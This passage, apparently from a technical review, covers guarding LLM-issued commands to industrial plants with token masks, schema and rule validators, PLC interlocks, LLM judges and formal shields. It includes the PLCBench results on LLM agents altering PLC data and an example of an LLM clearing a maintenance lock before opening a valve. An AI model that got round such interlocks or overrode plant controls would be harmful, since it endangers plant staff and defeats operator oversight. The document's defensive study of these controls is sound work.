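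*GrammarRL* (2026) changes the LLM instead. It generates texts under the mask, scores them once complete and adjusts the LLM towards the high-scoring ones, while a penalty keeps it close to the original model. Speculative decoding, in which a faster model drafts several tokens and the LLM accepts or replaces them, speeds up generation but doesn't remove the need for a correction. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends the analysis to this method and distinguishes the same two distributions.

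Ma and colleagues warn that masking can favour the shortest valid texts, which are correct in form but thin in content. But they suggest that safety-critical industries may prefer a strict guarantee to a distribution closer to the LLM's own. With SHIM, an engineer could have both. Corrections of this kind restore the LLM's relative probabilities for valid messages, but they don't improve its judgement. If the LLM gives FIC-10 a high probability for a bad reason, the corrected decoder will too.

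### Schema checks on finished text

An application can also check the form of a message after the LLM has finished it, by parsing the text and validating its fields against a schema. The usual language for such schemas is JSON Schema. For the tank, a schema could be:

```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "tag": {"enum": ["FIC-10", "NONE"]},
   "setpoint": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 60},
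   "minutes": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 60}},
 "required": ["tag", "setpoint", "minutes"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

The message with broken syntax fails in the parser, and the one for FIC-12 fails at the keyword `enum`, which lists the allowed values. The validator can report that the value failed at `enum`, which gives an engineer something to investigate.

JSON Schema can also limit the length of a list, require a string to match a pattern, and make one condition depend on another, such as requiring that the minutes not exceed 3 if the setpoint is above 50. But it cannot do arithmetic across fields, so a rule about the product of flow and time would have to become a table of such cases, each correct for only one assumed starting level.

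Many engines turn a JSON Schema into a token mask. This is harder than validation because a validator only checks finished text, whereas the engine must compute at every token whether a valid ending still exists. Geng and colleagues tested four open-source engines against the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features. They call an engine over-constrained if it blocks valid texts and under-constrained if it allows invalid ones. The table gives the number of categories in which each problem occurred at least once.

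| Problem | Outlines | Llamacpp | XGrammar | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine rejects the schema | 42 | 37 | 3 | 25 |
| Over-constrained | 16 | 18 | 5 | 7 |
| Under-constrained | 8 | 7 | 38 | 1 |

XGrammar accepted almost every schema, but in 38 categories it let through at least one text that the schema forbids. For a plant, this is the worst of the three failures because the engine appears to work while leaving compliance with the schema to the LLM. An engineer would discover a rejected schema before deployment. These results come from versions available around January 2025, so an engineer would need to repeat the test on the version in use.

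Newer engines still fail on some schemas. *DConstrain* (2026) describes an engine for diffusion language models, which don't have to write their tokens from left to right. The engine failed on 1,072 schemas, 18.6 per cent of its test set. In 285 cases it didn't support a keyword or a combination of keywords. In 178 it could not prove that the alternatives under `oneOf`, of which exactly one must apply, excluded each other. Another 274 schemas exceeded its limits on memory, time or size.

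Because of such gaps, an application should run an ordinary validator on the finished text even when a token mask constrained its generation. Geng and colleagues used a standard Python validation library to check whether the engines' outputs complied.

### Why retries can keep failing

A retry works well against a random slip and badly against a cause that stays in place. If each attempt fails independently with a probability of 20 per cent, three attempts in a row fail in 0.8 per cent of cases. Now suppose that in 10 per cent of cases the shift log in the prompt calls the inlet controller FIC-12, and the LLM copies the wrong tag every time. In the other 90 per cent of cases, each attempt fails independently with a probability of 11.1 per cent. The first attempt still fails 20 per cent of the time overall. But three in a row now fail in

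0.1 × 1³ + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 0.101

or 10.1 per cent of cases, more than twelve times as often. In general, if F is the probability of failure in a given situation, the chance that n attempts all fail is the average of Fⁿ over all situations. That average is never less than the average of F raised to the power n, and the two are equal only when F is the same everywhere.

The shared cause may be an error in the prompt, a schema that contradicts the instructions, or a length limit too short for any valid answer. At temperature zero, repeating the same prompt also tends to produce the same text, so a useful retry has to change something. Returning the validator's message, with its list of allowed tags, gives the LLM a way to avoid repeating the faulty log's error, but the LLM may then choose FIC-10 merely because it is on the list, as it did under the mask.

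Retries also give a wrong message more chances to pass. Suppose 38 per cent of attempts produce a good message that passes the check, 2 per cent produce a wrong message that passes, and the check rejects the other 60 per cent. If the application retries until a message passes, and the attempts are independent, the chance of sending the plant a wrong command rises from 2 per cent to 5 per cent (2/40). Allowing only a few attempts before using a fallback limits both problems.

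### One's own server or a hosted service

A company that runs the LLM on its own server controls the decoding loop, so it can choose the engine, keep its version fixed, run the JSON Schema test suite on it and log the mask at each step. It can also write a grammar for a format other than JSON, or add a correction such as SHIM, which needs the parser's internal state.

With a hosted service, the customer sends a schema along with the prompt, the provider applies the mask in its own data centre, and the customer sees only the finished text. Geng and colleagues tested OpenAI and Gemini in early 2025. OpenAI accepted 89 per cent of a collection of function-call schemas, but only 9 per cent of the hardest schemas collected from the code-sharing site GitHub. Gemini accepted 86 per cent of the function-call schemas, 8 per cent of the easy GitHub ones and less than 1 per cent of most other collections.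 When OpenAI accepted a schema, between 92 and 100 per cent of the outputs complied, depending on the collection. Geng and colleagues conclude that the providers chose to support only the features they could enforce reliably. The acceptance rates are too old to describe the services today, but supporting only those features suits a plant, whose messages can be simple enough to need only a few.

A customer can't verify the mask used by a hosted service, and the provider may change it without notice. The plant's own software therefore has to parse and validate the text it receives, however reliable the service has been. The mask still saves time because fewer messages fail. If the company runs the model on its own server, the same validation guards against faults in the engine.

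### Grammars that change during generation

A fixed grammar works for the tank because an engineer can list the tags in advance. An LLM that writes a PLC program invents names as it goes. It might declare `InletFlow` and later refer to `InflowRate`. Both are legal identifiers, so an ordinary grammar for the programming language accepts the line, and the mistake is found only when the compiler looks for `InflowRate`.

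Zhang and colleagues call such names ghost references and remove them with decode-time grammars. While the LLM writes, their system records the names, fields or functions that exist at that point, adding each new declaration before the next part begins. Wherever a reference is due, the system builds a small grammar that allows only the suitable names on record. In one of their examples, a program for a graphics processor, the mask for ordinary identifiers allowed 32,451 first tokens, and the LLM wrote the name of a memory buffer that didn't exist. The decode-time grammar allowed only the buffers that the program had declared.

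Zhang and colleagues also prove that no finite set of grammars prepared in advance can do the same job. Each prepared grammar has a fixed list of names, and the LLM may declare a name that is on none of the lists. The grammar must then either block legitimate references to that name or accept any name, including undeclared ones. They tested languages for graphics processors, databases and network equipment, not PLC languages, but PLC programs with declared variables raise the same difficulty.

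When a grammar changes partway through a text, the parser has already processed the beginning under the old rules. A simple engine would reparse everything from the start. Hua and colleagues avoid this with GramDelta, a system that finds the points in the earlier text where a new rule could have applied and works out only the consequences of that rule. They prove that the resulting parser state is identical to the one from a full restart.

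GramDelta can only add rules, so it can handle new declarations but not a maintenance lock, which removes a permitted tag. If a technician locks the inlet while the LLM is writing, the engine would have to rebuild its state under the smaller grammar, and the message might already contain the inlet's tag.

### Types and rules that depend on context

A decoder can also enforce rules about how the parts of a text fit together. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) describes a system that does this for types and for variable scope, the part of a program where a variable exists. The system splits the grammar of a small programming language, sLua, into templates for separate constructs, such as an expression that yields a string. When the LLM reaches such a construct, the system fills the template with the variables and functions that are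 in scope and have the right type. Where the text could continue in several ways, the system keeps a parser for each and drops those that the next piece of text contradicts.

The method generates one segment at a time, so it must detect where each segment ends. A pattern for whole numbers matches the 1 in 10 as well as the full number. The researchers therefore require patterns that can't match both a text and a longer text that begins with it, so they include the symbol that ends the number, such as a closing bracket. When a token spans two segments, the method carries the overlapping part forward as the required start of the second. The resulting programs are free of type and scope errors. With further restrictions on the language and on the functions a program may call, the method can also guarantee that the program terminates and runs without errors, which the researchers demonstrated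 on scripts for a video game. These guarantees don't cover whether the program takes the right action, such as opening the correct valve.

*SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, 2026) attaches logical rules to the grammar. One of its tasks is Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle in which a robot hand stacks coloured blocks. The grammar describes sequences of actions, and an attached rule allows the hand to pick up a block only if the hand is empty. For each candidate token, a logic solver tests whether at least one way of parsing the text so far still satisfies every rule. The mask then excludes actions that are impossible in the puzzle's current state as well as those with bad syntax.

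Albinhassan and colleagues distinguish valid action sequences from correct ones. For example, picking up a block and putting it down again breaks no rule, but it doesn't build the required stack. Their system therefore searches among the valid sequences and scores each by how well it achieves the goal. This only works when someone can state the goal and compute the score, and the time needed to check the rules grows exponentially in the worst case. The system also starts from a complete and correct description of the blocks, and an equivalent description may not be available for a plant with drifting sensors.

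SEM-CTRL checks semantics during decoding, while PRISM, the document generator by Ma and colleagues, leaves such checks until the text is complete. Checking later makes each decoding step simpler, but the LLM may write a long document around a wrong reference. PRISM's mask also enforces structure only up to a fixed depth of nesting.

A program extracts some of PRISM's rules from existing technical schemas. An LLM reads specifications written in ordinary language and proposes others, such as the rule that an event reporting an operation must refer to an existing operation. PRISM checks that the terms in a proposed rule match known entities and that the rule doesn't contradict the others. It uses these proposed rules only in the later validators, never in the mask. If the LLM misreads a specification, the resulting rule can still pass both checks, and the validators will then enforce it as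 strictly as any other rule.

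## What rule validators guarantee

A rule validator, the kind of check that can stop the command to the locked inlet valve, computes a yes-or-no function of the command c, the plant state s and the rule set R:

V(c, s, R) = allow, if r(c, s) is true for every rule r in R

V(c, s, R) = deny, otherwise

Here the command includes the identity of its sender, and the plant state includes a log of recent commands and completed procedure steps.

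### The usual checks

Six kinds of check recur in published designs. The table gives an invented rule of each kind for the tank.

| Check | Rule for the tank | What the validator reads |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | FIC-10 exists and accepts setpoints | Equipment list |
| Range | The setpoint lies between 0 and 60 | Equipment list |
| Interlock | The inlet has no maintenance lock; a setpoint above 20 requires a level below 900 litres | Plant state |
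| Authority | The sender may change setpoints | Credentials of the connection |
| Procedure | Someone has verified the level reading and put the controller in automatic | Procedure file, log of completed steps |
| Evidence | Any alarm that the LLM cites is in the alarm record | Trusted record |

Joo and Kim's code check for the Korean air-handling plant runs in a fixed order. It tests whether the tag is on the list for that run, whether the value is in range and whether a person has recently written a value to the plant. It then applies limits on the size of each step and on the total change, both per hour and cumulatively, and enforces a waiting time between changes. If the command passes, the software writes the value, reads it back and logs it.

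A command's authority has to be established outside the message, because an LLM can write that the shift supervisor approved it. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, point out that the text can show that such a claim was made, but not whether it is true. Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, used access keys instead. Their LLM wrote recipes for a machine that coats mirrors with very thin layers of metal and carbon. Each key has one of three permission levels, and the control software checks every incoming command against its key's level.

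Procedure rules can vary with the type of action and the condition of the plant. In the simulated chemical plant that Vyas and Mercangöz built, changing a setpoint requires the loop to be in automatic and its measurement to be verified. Opening the valve that rapidly vents the reactor requires evidence about the pressure and a recovery plan. After a plant trip, the rules forbid setpoint changes. The LLM has to cite a hash-chained ledger, in which each entry carries a digital fingerprint of the previous one so that later alterations can be detected.

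### Turning the plant diagram into a graph

Some rules concern equipment that the command doesn't mention. For example, shutting a valve may starve a pump two pipes away. The piping and instrumentation diagram is the engineering drawing that shows how every vessel, pump, valve and instrument is connected, and gives the tag of each. Software can turn a machine-readable version of this drawing into a graph, with a node for each item and an arrow for each pipe, pointing in the direction of flow. A second kind of arrow represents signals, for example from a controller to its valve.

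*Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) validates an LLM's proposals by searching such a graph. The search checks whether the tag exists, whether the equipment can be actuated, whether the proposal is consistent with the equipment's fail state (the position a valve takes when it loses air or power), and what the action would affect downstream.

Suppose the tank drains through a valve, XV-11, to a running pump, P-11, and then to a heater, H-12. The LLM proposes shutting XV-11. A validator could proceed as follows:

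1. It looks up XV-11 in the graph and denies the command if there is no such node.
2. It checks that XV-11 has an actuator. A flow meter would fail here, because it only measures.
3. It follows the pipe arrows forward from XV-11 and lists everything it reaches, in this case P-11 and H-12.
4. It tests the rules for each item on the list. One rule requires every running pump to have an open path from a vessel. With XV-11 treated as shut, a backward search from P-11 reaches no vessel, so the validator denies the command and names P-11 as the reason.

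If a bypass pipe around XV-11 were open, the backward search would reach the tank and the command would pass. Each search visits every node and arrow at most once, so it takes little time even on a large plant. Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant has a knowledge graph with 680 nodes and 1,157 relations, covering equipment, alarms and interlocks as well as piping.

The search shows which items a command can affect, but not how much or how soon. It doesn't show whether the bypass carries enough flow for P-11. It also misses any influence that has no arrow. The graph of the Korean plant links the chilled-water setpoint to the temperature of the supply water, then the supply air, then the test chamber, because the plant's records list those effects. The graph has no arrow for an upper limit that one controller places on another. Joo and Kim give their graph to the LLM as background knowledge,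 but a validator that searched it would have the same gaps.

Control logic creates further paths that don't appear as pipes. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (2026) describes a graph built from the exported program of a gas turbine controller, in which signals connect small function blocks such as comparators and timers. The assistant searches this graph to answer engineers' questions, but the same kind of search could show which interlocks depend on a signal that a command would change.

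A graph is only as accurate as the drawing it is built from. Vyas and Mercangöz generate their diagram from the simulator's own definitions and automatically compare the documented interlocks with the working ones. In an old plant, though, the drawing may omit a bypass fitted last year.

### Why the command text is not enough

Taukoor and colleagues prove that a validator can't determine from a command's text alone whether the command is safe if its safety depends on the plant state. For these commands, the validator must be connected to live plant data, which is more complicated than checking only the text.

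Let σ(c, s) be the correct verdict on command c in state s, and let f(c) be any function that reads only the command. Suppose that the same command needs opposite verdicts in two states:

σ(c, s₁) = allow and σ(c, s₂) = deny

The function receives the same c both times, so it returns the same verdict both times and is wrong in one of the two states. Random answers don't help. If f allows the command with probability q, it is right in s₁ with probability q and in s₂ with probability 1 − q. The expected number of correct verdicts is

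q + (1 − q) = 1

out of two, whatever the value of q.

Whether a command is acceptable can depend on the state of the plant. In an example from Taukoor and colleagues, opening a mixing tank's inlet valve to fill it is acceptable when the tank is 50 per cent full but not when it is 96 per cent full. Similarly, the tank command for 25 litres a minute should be allowed when the inlet is unlocked and denied when the technician has set the maintenance lock.

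The proof holds however capable f is, so a larger LLM or a better prompt doesn't change the result. Adding the plant's rules to the prompt doesn't help either, because the rules are the same in both states and the two inputs remain identical. Text is sufficient only where the verdict doesn't depend on the state. For example, whatever the tank's state, a setpoint of 75 for FIC-10 is out of range and a request to bypass a trip is unacceptable.

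The same argument applies to a validator that reads only part of the plant state. If it reads the tank level but not the lock, it cannot distinguish two states that differ only in the lock. An engineer can therefore find some faults without running the validator, by listing the values each rule uses and checking whether the validator receives them all. Taukoor and colleagues call this an answerability audit and apply it to LLMs that judge commands. Without the state, none of the LLMs could reliably tell the paired cases apart.

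### The exact guarantee

A rule validator blocks every command that would break an encoded rule, provided that its reading of the plant is correct and still current when the command takes effect. Formally, let ŝ be the validator's reading of the plant at the time of the check, and s the actual state when the command takes effect. If the validator allows a command c, every rule in R is true of (c, ŝ). If ŝ and s also agree on every value the rules use, every rule is true of (c, s) as well.

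Like the proof for token masks, this guarantee holds for any LLM and any prompt, including one an attacker wrote. It assumes that the validator applies the rules correctly, that the plant executes exactly the command the validator checked, and that the LLM has no other route to the equipment.

A rule validator guarantees that an output follows its rules, but not that the result will be good. Penkov and colleagues note that a recipe can pass every check on their machine and still produce a poor mirror, because the checks contain no model of the coating process. They therefore judged the mirrors separately by measuring how they reflect X-rays.

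### Missing and wrong rules

A validator can't enforce a rule that nobody has encoded. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* measures the coverage of its railway rules against a fixed total to make such gaps visible. A wrong rule is harder to notice than a missing one, and the paper leaves the review of rules to people.

On the coating machine, the limits on how fast power may rise and how long a run may last are project policy, which the operator applies from a written document. The machine's interlocks don't enforce them. If the operator delegated the work to the LLM and relied on the interlocks, nothing would enforce those limits, and the operator would get no warning.

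In the extreme case, the rule set is empty and the formula for V allows every command, because there is no rule to break. A rule file that fails to load would have this effect. Default denial prevents this by allowing a command only if a rule explicitly permits it. When no reference patterns are loaded, the recipe validator that Penkov and colleagues used reports that it can't validate the recipe. Misra and colleagues similarly treat an empty set of scored checks as a configuration error.

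### Bad and outdated readings

A validator can apply a correct rule correctly and still pass a setpoint that trips the tank if the level sensor is wrong. Suppose the tank holds 940 litres but the sensor reads 880. A setpoint of 60 litres a minute passes the rule that requires a level below 900. With 20 litres a minute draining, the tank gains 40 litres a minute and trips in 15 seconds.

Plant operators often know which instruments are unreliable. At the Korean plant, the relative humidity sensors are unreliable below about 5 per cent, where the plant mostly operates, so its rules give priority to the dew-point sensors. One dew-point sensor, inside the chamber, reads high, and nobody uses it for judgements. A validator's rules should also account for these faults, and the validator should deny a command if a reading needed for the check is missing or marked as faulty.

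A correct reading can also go out of date. Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. *Mind the Gap* (2025) defines it for LLM agents as a case where one step reads or validates the state and a later step acts on it, but an attacker or some other process changes the state in between. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), which studies LLM agents that operate web browsers, describes pages that change without an attacker because a slow component finishes loading while the agent is choosing where to click.

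In a plant, the LLM might receive the state at noon, answer 40 seconds later, and have its command take effect two seconds after that. If the gateway reads the state again just before its verdict, the gap shrinks from 42 seconds to perhaps one or two. For a quantity that changes gradually, a margin can cover the rest. If a level can rise by at most v litres a second and the remaining delay is at most δ seconds, the rule should use

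L − vδ

instead of the limit L. The tank can gain at most 40 litres a minute, so a delay of six seconds calls for a margin of 4 litres, and the limit of 900 becomes 896.

No margin works for a maintenance lock, because it is either on or off and can change at any moment. The tank command lasts ten minutes, and the technician may set the lock in the third minute, so a check must keep running for as long as the command is in force. Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant while the LLM and the validator worked, so their experiments don't show how much harm the gap causes.

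The gateway can also fail to detect whether its commands took effect. On the coating machine, the software reports success as soon as it accepts a request, and a later refusal by an interlock appears only in the event log. In one case, the software accepted a wrongly formatted command and discarded it without a record, so the caller treated a power supply as on when it was off. If the connection breaks during a command, the caller can't determine whether the command took effect. Penkov and colleagues therefore recommend reading the device state after every command. After a reconnection, their bridge repeats only read requests, since a repeated command might be executed twice.

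### Commands that pass one at a time

A rule that limits each setpoint change to 10 litres a minute doesn't stop an LLM from raising the setpoint from 20 to 60 in four steps. The hourly and cumulative limits on the Korean plant prevent this for a single setpoint. Combinations of commands to different equipment are harder to control.

Suppose a tank's inlet is closed and its drain is open. One rule allows the drain to shut only if the inlet flow is zero. Another allows inflow only if the drain is open. The LLM submits a plan to shut the drain and then set the inlet to 25 litres a minute. If the validator tests both commands against the same reading of the plant, both pass, and the tank fills with its drain shut. To prevent this, the validator has to test the inlet command against the state that the drain command will produce. The same fault can occur if an operator and an LLM each send one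 of the commands at the same moment, unless the gateway handles commands strictly one after another.

Even when every reading is up to date, a series of permitted commands can bring the plant to a state that breaks no rule but where no permitted command can prevent a trip. To exclude such states, a check has to account for what can happen afterwards, which requires a model of the plant.

### Refusing a useful command

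A validator that rejects every command still meets the guarantee, so the guarantee does not limit how many useful commands a validator refuses. Such refusals can be harmful. In the simulated chemical plant, when the pump that returns liquid to the distillation column failed and nobody intervened, the plant stopped 6.9 minutes later. Starting the standby pump prevents the stop, but only if the command gets through in time.

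Some commands are rejected only because of errors in the record submitted with them. Vyas and Mercangöz found that proposals rejected by the ADMIT checks had often skipped a procedure step, listed steps in the wrong order or cited evidence that wasn't in the ledger. In the later version of their experiment, the LLM could correct the record and resubmit the same command without the software treating it as a new action.

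An outdated reading can also cause refusals. On the coating machine, the list of active alarms keeps its entries until an operator resets it, so a rule that denied commands during an alarm would keep denying them after the cause had gone. Misra and colleagues count verification, holding and escalation as valid actions, so that an LLM with poor evidence has something acceptable to propose.

### Gateway or PLC

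A gateway can apply all six kinds of check because it receives the sender's credentials, the cited evidence and the procedure log along with the command. It is also ordinary software, so engineers can update it without changing the controller's program. However, it delays commands, and some might reach the controller by another route.

A PLC can't apply rules about evidence or procedure, but it can read the maintenance lock and apply the setpoint in the same scan. Gas turbine controllers typically repeat their logic every few tens of milliseconds, according to *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*. An interlock in such a controller would respond to a new lock within about one cycle and keep checking throughout the ten-minute tank command. It would also apply to commands that bypass the gateway.

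That last property matters if nothing else restricts access to the controller. *PLCBench* (2026) reports attacks by LLM agents on real PLC software connected to simulated plants. In 141 of the 142 attempts in which the agent read controller data, it went on to make a change that the controller accepted. The researchers had deliberately left the controllers writable, so the figure isn't an estimate for working plants. They suggest rejecting changes that conflict with the operating mode or the process state, though they didn't test this defence. They also advise that independent safety mechanisms shouldn't depend on data that the same connection can write. If the tank's maintenance lock were a writable value in the PLC, an LLM with access could clear the lock and then open the valve.

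Penkov and colleagues put their checks between these two places, in the control application that drives the hardware. The bridge that connects the LLM only forwards requests. Those requests pass through the same interlocks as commands from the operators' panels, so an action that is blocked from a panel is also blocked for the LLM. The vacuum and gas systems have stronger protection because a PLC runs them, and the workstation that receives the LLM's recipes can read their state but cannot command them. Nobody has deliberately tried to defeat these arrangements.

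For the tank, the lock belongs in the PLC, where it can still catch a change that happens after the gateway's check. The rules on authority, procedure and evidence belong in the gateway. It makes sense to test the lock in the gateway too, so that the LLM gets a reason for the refusal. Taukoor and colleagues likewise recommend checking commands against trusted current state before they reach the controller, and keeping independent interlocks inside it.

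### Why an LLM judge offers no such guarantee

An LLM judge can receive the plant state and the rules, so the proof about command text doesn't rule out a correct verdict. But the verdict isn't guaranteed to follow from the rules. For example, the judge may approve a command to a locked valve even though the lock is listed in its prompt. A persuasive explanation attached to a bad proposal can also influence the judge, but it has no effect on a rule validator.

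A low error rate in testing doesn't make up for this, because the judge's mistakes may coincide with the proposer's. Suppose that 5 per cent of proposals are bad and the judge misses one bad proposal in ten. If the misses were spread evenly, 0.5 per cent of all proposals would be bad and approved. Now suppose that four-fifths of the bad proposals come from a misleading entry in the shift log, which the judge also reads, and that it misses 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. The share becomes

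0.04 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.037

or 3.7 per cent, more than seven times as much.

A judge may still detect a problem that no rule covers, such as a setpoint change unrelated to the fault. An application can use the judge safely by requiring approval from both the judge and the rule validator. Every command that reaches the plant has then passed the validator, so the guarantee still holds, though the judge adds some refusals. If the application instead lets the judge override the validator's refusals, a command that breaks an encoded rule can reach the plant whenever the judge wrongly approves it.

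## What formal supervisors and plant models guarantee

A check that uses a model of how the plant responds can also reject otherwise permitted commands that would make a trip unavoidable. A digital twin uses the model to forecast one course of events, while a formal supervisor comes with a proof that covers every course the model allows.

### The tank's safe flow

A digital twin applies the proposed command to its simulation, advances it in small steps to the end of a fixed period, the horizon, and compares each predicted value with its limit. For the tank, the simulation is one equation. If the inlet delivers q litres a minute and the drain removes d, the level after ten minutes is

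L(10) = 800 + 10(q − d)

The level stays below the 950-litre trip as long as q < d + 15, where q is the flow and d is the drain, both in litres a minute. With the usual drain of 20, a constant flow must therefore stay below 35.

If debris has cut the drain to 10 litres a minute, the same inflow of 35 raises the level by 25 litres a minute and trips the tank after 150/25 = 6 minutes. The forecast was correct for a drain of 20 but did not show that the command was safe at 10. An engineer who wants a command to be safe for any drain between 10 and 20 has to plan for 10, which lowers the inflow limit to 25. This lower limit gives up 10 litres a minute of inflow whenever the drain is clear. With a drain of 10, the sensible command of 25 litres a minute for ten minutes ends exactly at the trip level, so a strict check would refuse it and accept 24.

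One extra forecast was enough here because a weaker drain always means a higher level. Most plants have no single worst case. A tank may overfill if the drain is weak or run dry if it is strong, and with several uncertain quantities the worst combination may lie somewhere in the middle of their ranges. Random forecasts help but can't guarantee that the worst case is covered. If one case in a hundred involves a blockage, the chance that a hundred random forecasts all miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Misra and colleagues accordingly treat the simulation in their T4 tier as evidence about consequences, and state that their framework doesn't have the guarantees of a formally verified safety mechanism.

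The limit of 25 also assumes that nothing corrects the flow during the ten minutes. A mechanism that can step in partway through may allow a much higher limit, provided someone can prove it will always step in soon enough.

### Supervisory control of discrete events

Control engineers have had a theory of such proofs since the 1980s. Ramadge and Wonham reduced the problem of finding a supervisor to a calculation on sets of event sequences in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*. Their survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), sets out the theory for plants that change by separate events, such as a valve opening or a machine breaking down.

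The plant model is an automaton, a set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with an event. Ramadge and Wonham divide the events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can disable, and uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown, which it can't. The supervisor observes each event and then disables controllable events as needed. An LLM's commands would be controllable events, and the proof holds whichever of them the LLM requests.

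A crude automaton for the tank could have five states. "Low" means a level below 850 litres, and "high" means 850 to 950. When the inlet is open, it fills the tank faster than the drain empties it.

| State | Controllable events | Uncontrollable events |
|---|---|---|
| Low, inlet shut | Open | None |
| Low, inlet open | Shut | Rise to high |
| High, inlet open | Shut | Rise to the trip |
| High, inlet shut | Open | Fall to low |
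| Tripped | None | None |

Let L be the set of all event sequences that the plant can produce, Σᵤ the set of uncontrollable events, and K the set of sequences that the engineer permits, including the beginning of every permitted sequence. K is controllable if

KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K

In words, if the plant has followed a permitted sequence and an uncontrollable event can come next, the sequence with that event added must also be permitted. Ramadge and Wonham prove that a supervisor can produce exactly the behaviour K if and only if K is nonempty and meets this condition, so a supervisor can't enforce a rule that an uncontrollable event may break.

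When K fails the test, the supervisor has to permit less. If two sets of sequences are controllable, so is their union, because any sequence in the union already belongs to a set that satisfies the condition. Every K therefore contains a single largest controllable set. The supervisor that enforces it is the least restrictive one possible, since any other supervisor that keeps the plant within K allows the same sequences or fewer. An algorithm finds this set by repeated deletion. For the rule that the tank must never trip, it works as follows:

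1. Delete the tripped state.
2. Delete "high, inlet open", because a rise from there leads to the deleted state and the supervisor can't disable a rise.
3. Delete "low, inlet open", because a rise from there leads to the state deleted in step 2.
4. Disable "open" in the starting state, "low, inlet shut", because it leads to a deleted state.

The tank never trips under this supervisor because the inlet never opens. This result is correct for the model. The automaton has no clock, so the second rise might follow the first immediately, and a classical supervisor can permit the inlet to shut but can't force it to. In *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, Reniers and Cai (2024) let the supervisor force certain events to happen before an uncontrollable one, and prove that a least restrictive supervisor still exists. If the supervisor can force the inlet to shut as soon as the level becomes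 high, the tank can fill safely. Forcing is a fair assumption here, because even at 60 litres a minute in and 20 out, the level takes two and a half minutes to climb from 850 to 950, and a valve shuts much faster than that.

A supervisor can also keep a plant safe by trapping it in a state where no work ever finishes. To prevent this, Ramadge and Wonham mark the states that represent completed tasks and can require that the plant always be able to reach one. Their example is a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. The two must never meet, both must always be able to return to their starting rooms, and the supervisor can close every door except one. There are 25 joint positions, but the computed supervisor needs only two states. If the cat leaves its starting room, the supervisor shuts the mouse in its own, and the cat may roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves, the supervisor shuts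 the cat in, and the mouse may enter only rooms from which it can get back.

### Shields

A shield is a formal supervisor computed from a game between a program and its environment. The two take turns, and the program loses if the plant ever breaks a safety rule. The environment may do anything that the plant model allows. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) develops shields for programs that learn by trial and error, but the construction doesn't depend on how the program chooses its actions.

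Let F(x, u, w) be the next state when the plant is in state x, the program chooses action u and the environment does w. The winning region W is the largest set of safe states with this property:

for every x in W there is an action u such that F(x, u, w) is in W for every w

To compute W, software starts with all the safe states, deletes those where no action is guaranteed to keep the system in the remaining set, and repeats until nothing changes. The shield then allows only actions that keep the system in W whatever the environment does. According to *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), the computation needed to build and solve the game grows in proportion to the number of states.

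Alshiekh and colleagues use a 100-litre hot-water tank as an example. The open inlet delivers 1 to 2 litres a second, and the outflow is 0 to 1 litre a second. The inlet valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear, and the tank must neither overflow nor run dry. The game has 602 states, and its solution forbids opening the inlet above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres a second adds 6 litres if nothing flows out. Opening it at 94 litres could therefore fill the tank to 100 and make it overflow, while opening it at 93 would bring the level to 99 at most. A rule that shut the inlet at 99 litres would act too late, since the valve might have opened only a second before and would have to stay open for two more.

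The shield can act before the program chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by checking the chosen action and replacing it if it is unsafe. With an LLM, the list could go into the schema for each request, but as with locked tags, the plant would still have to check the action when it arrives.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that every run under the shield obeys the safety rules and always leaves the program at least one action. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could turn it into a violation. These guarantees hold only while the real plant matches the model. The construction requires the program to be safe only in environments that match the model, so it counts any departure as a permanent win for the program. For example, if a worn inlet valve delivers 3 litres a second, a rate the model rules out, the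 shield permits every action once the readings contradict the model. An engineer should therefore connect that state to an alarm and a fallback.

### A shield around an LLM-controlled robot

Rodríguez and Sánchez presented their shielded four-legged robot at KR 2026, a conference on knowledge representation. An LLM translates each instruction into a 17-bit action that encodes the robot's foot contacts, gait, speed, turning and posture. Another 20 bits describe conditions such as terrain, slope, nearest obstacle, wind and battery level. Besides the speed limit on slippery ground, the rules forbid galloping on steep slopes and jumping on a low battery. The shield also has a memory, so it can enforce rules about sequences, such as stopping after several slips in a row.

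The instructions came either from a person or from a planner, a further LLM call that set its own instructions. In a third arrangement, another LLM call explained each of the shield's corrections to the planner. All the LLM roles used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none had access to the formal rules. Rodríguez and Sánchez simulated four versions of the robot in 120 scenarios each, with 1,000 control steps per scenario. Each row of the table therefore covers 480,000 steps without the shield and 480,000 with it.

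| Source of instructions | Violations without shield | Violations with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 495 | 0 |
| Planner | 560 | 0 |
| Planner with explanations | 356 | 0 |

Without the shield, the LLM broke a rule about once every thousand steps. With the shield, it broke none, as the proof predicts, which shows that the software implements the shield correctly. This result provides little evidence that the plant model is accurate, because the simulation met the shield's assumptions. One assumption was that the slope changes by at most two units per step, and the simulated slope never changed faster. Rodríguez and Sánchez acknowledge that a physical robot would add sensor noise and more complicated contact with the ground.

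In a separate test with vague or odd instructions, such as "Show us how nervous you are", the shield reduced the robot's average speed by about a third, from 10.95 to 7.08 on a scale up to 15. The LLM alone caused 123 violations in these 160 scenarios, and the shielded system caused none. Rodríguez and Sánchez counted moments of instability in the runs without the shield but not in the runs with it, so the test doesn't show whether the shield made the robot more stable.

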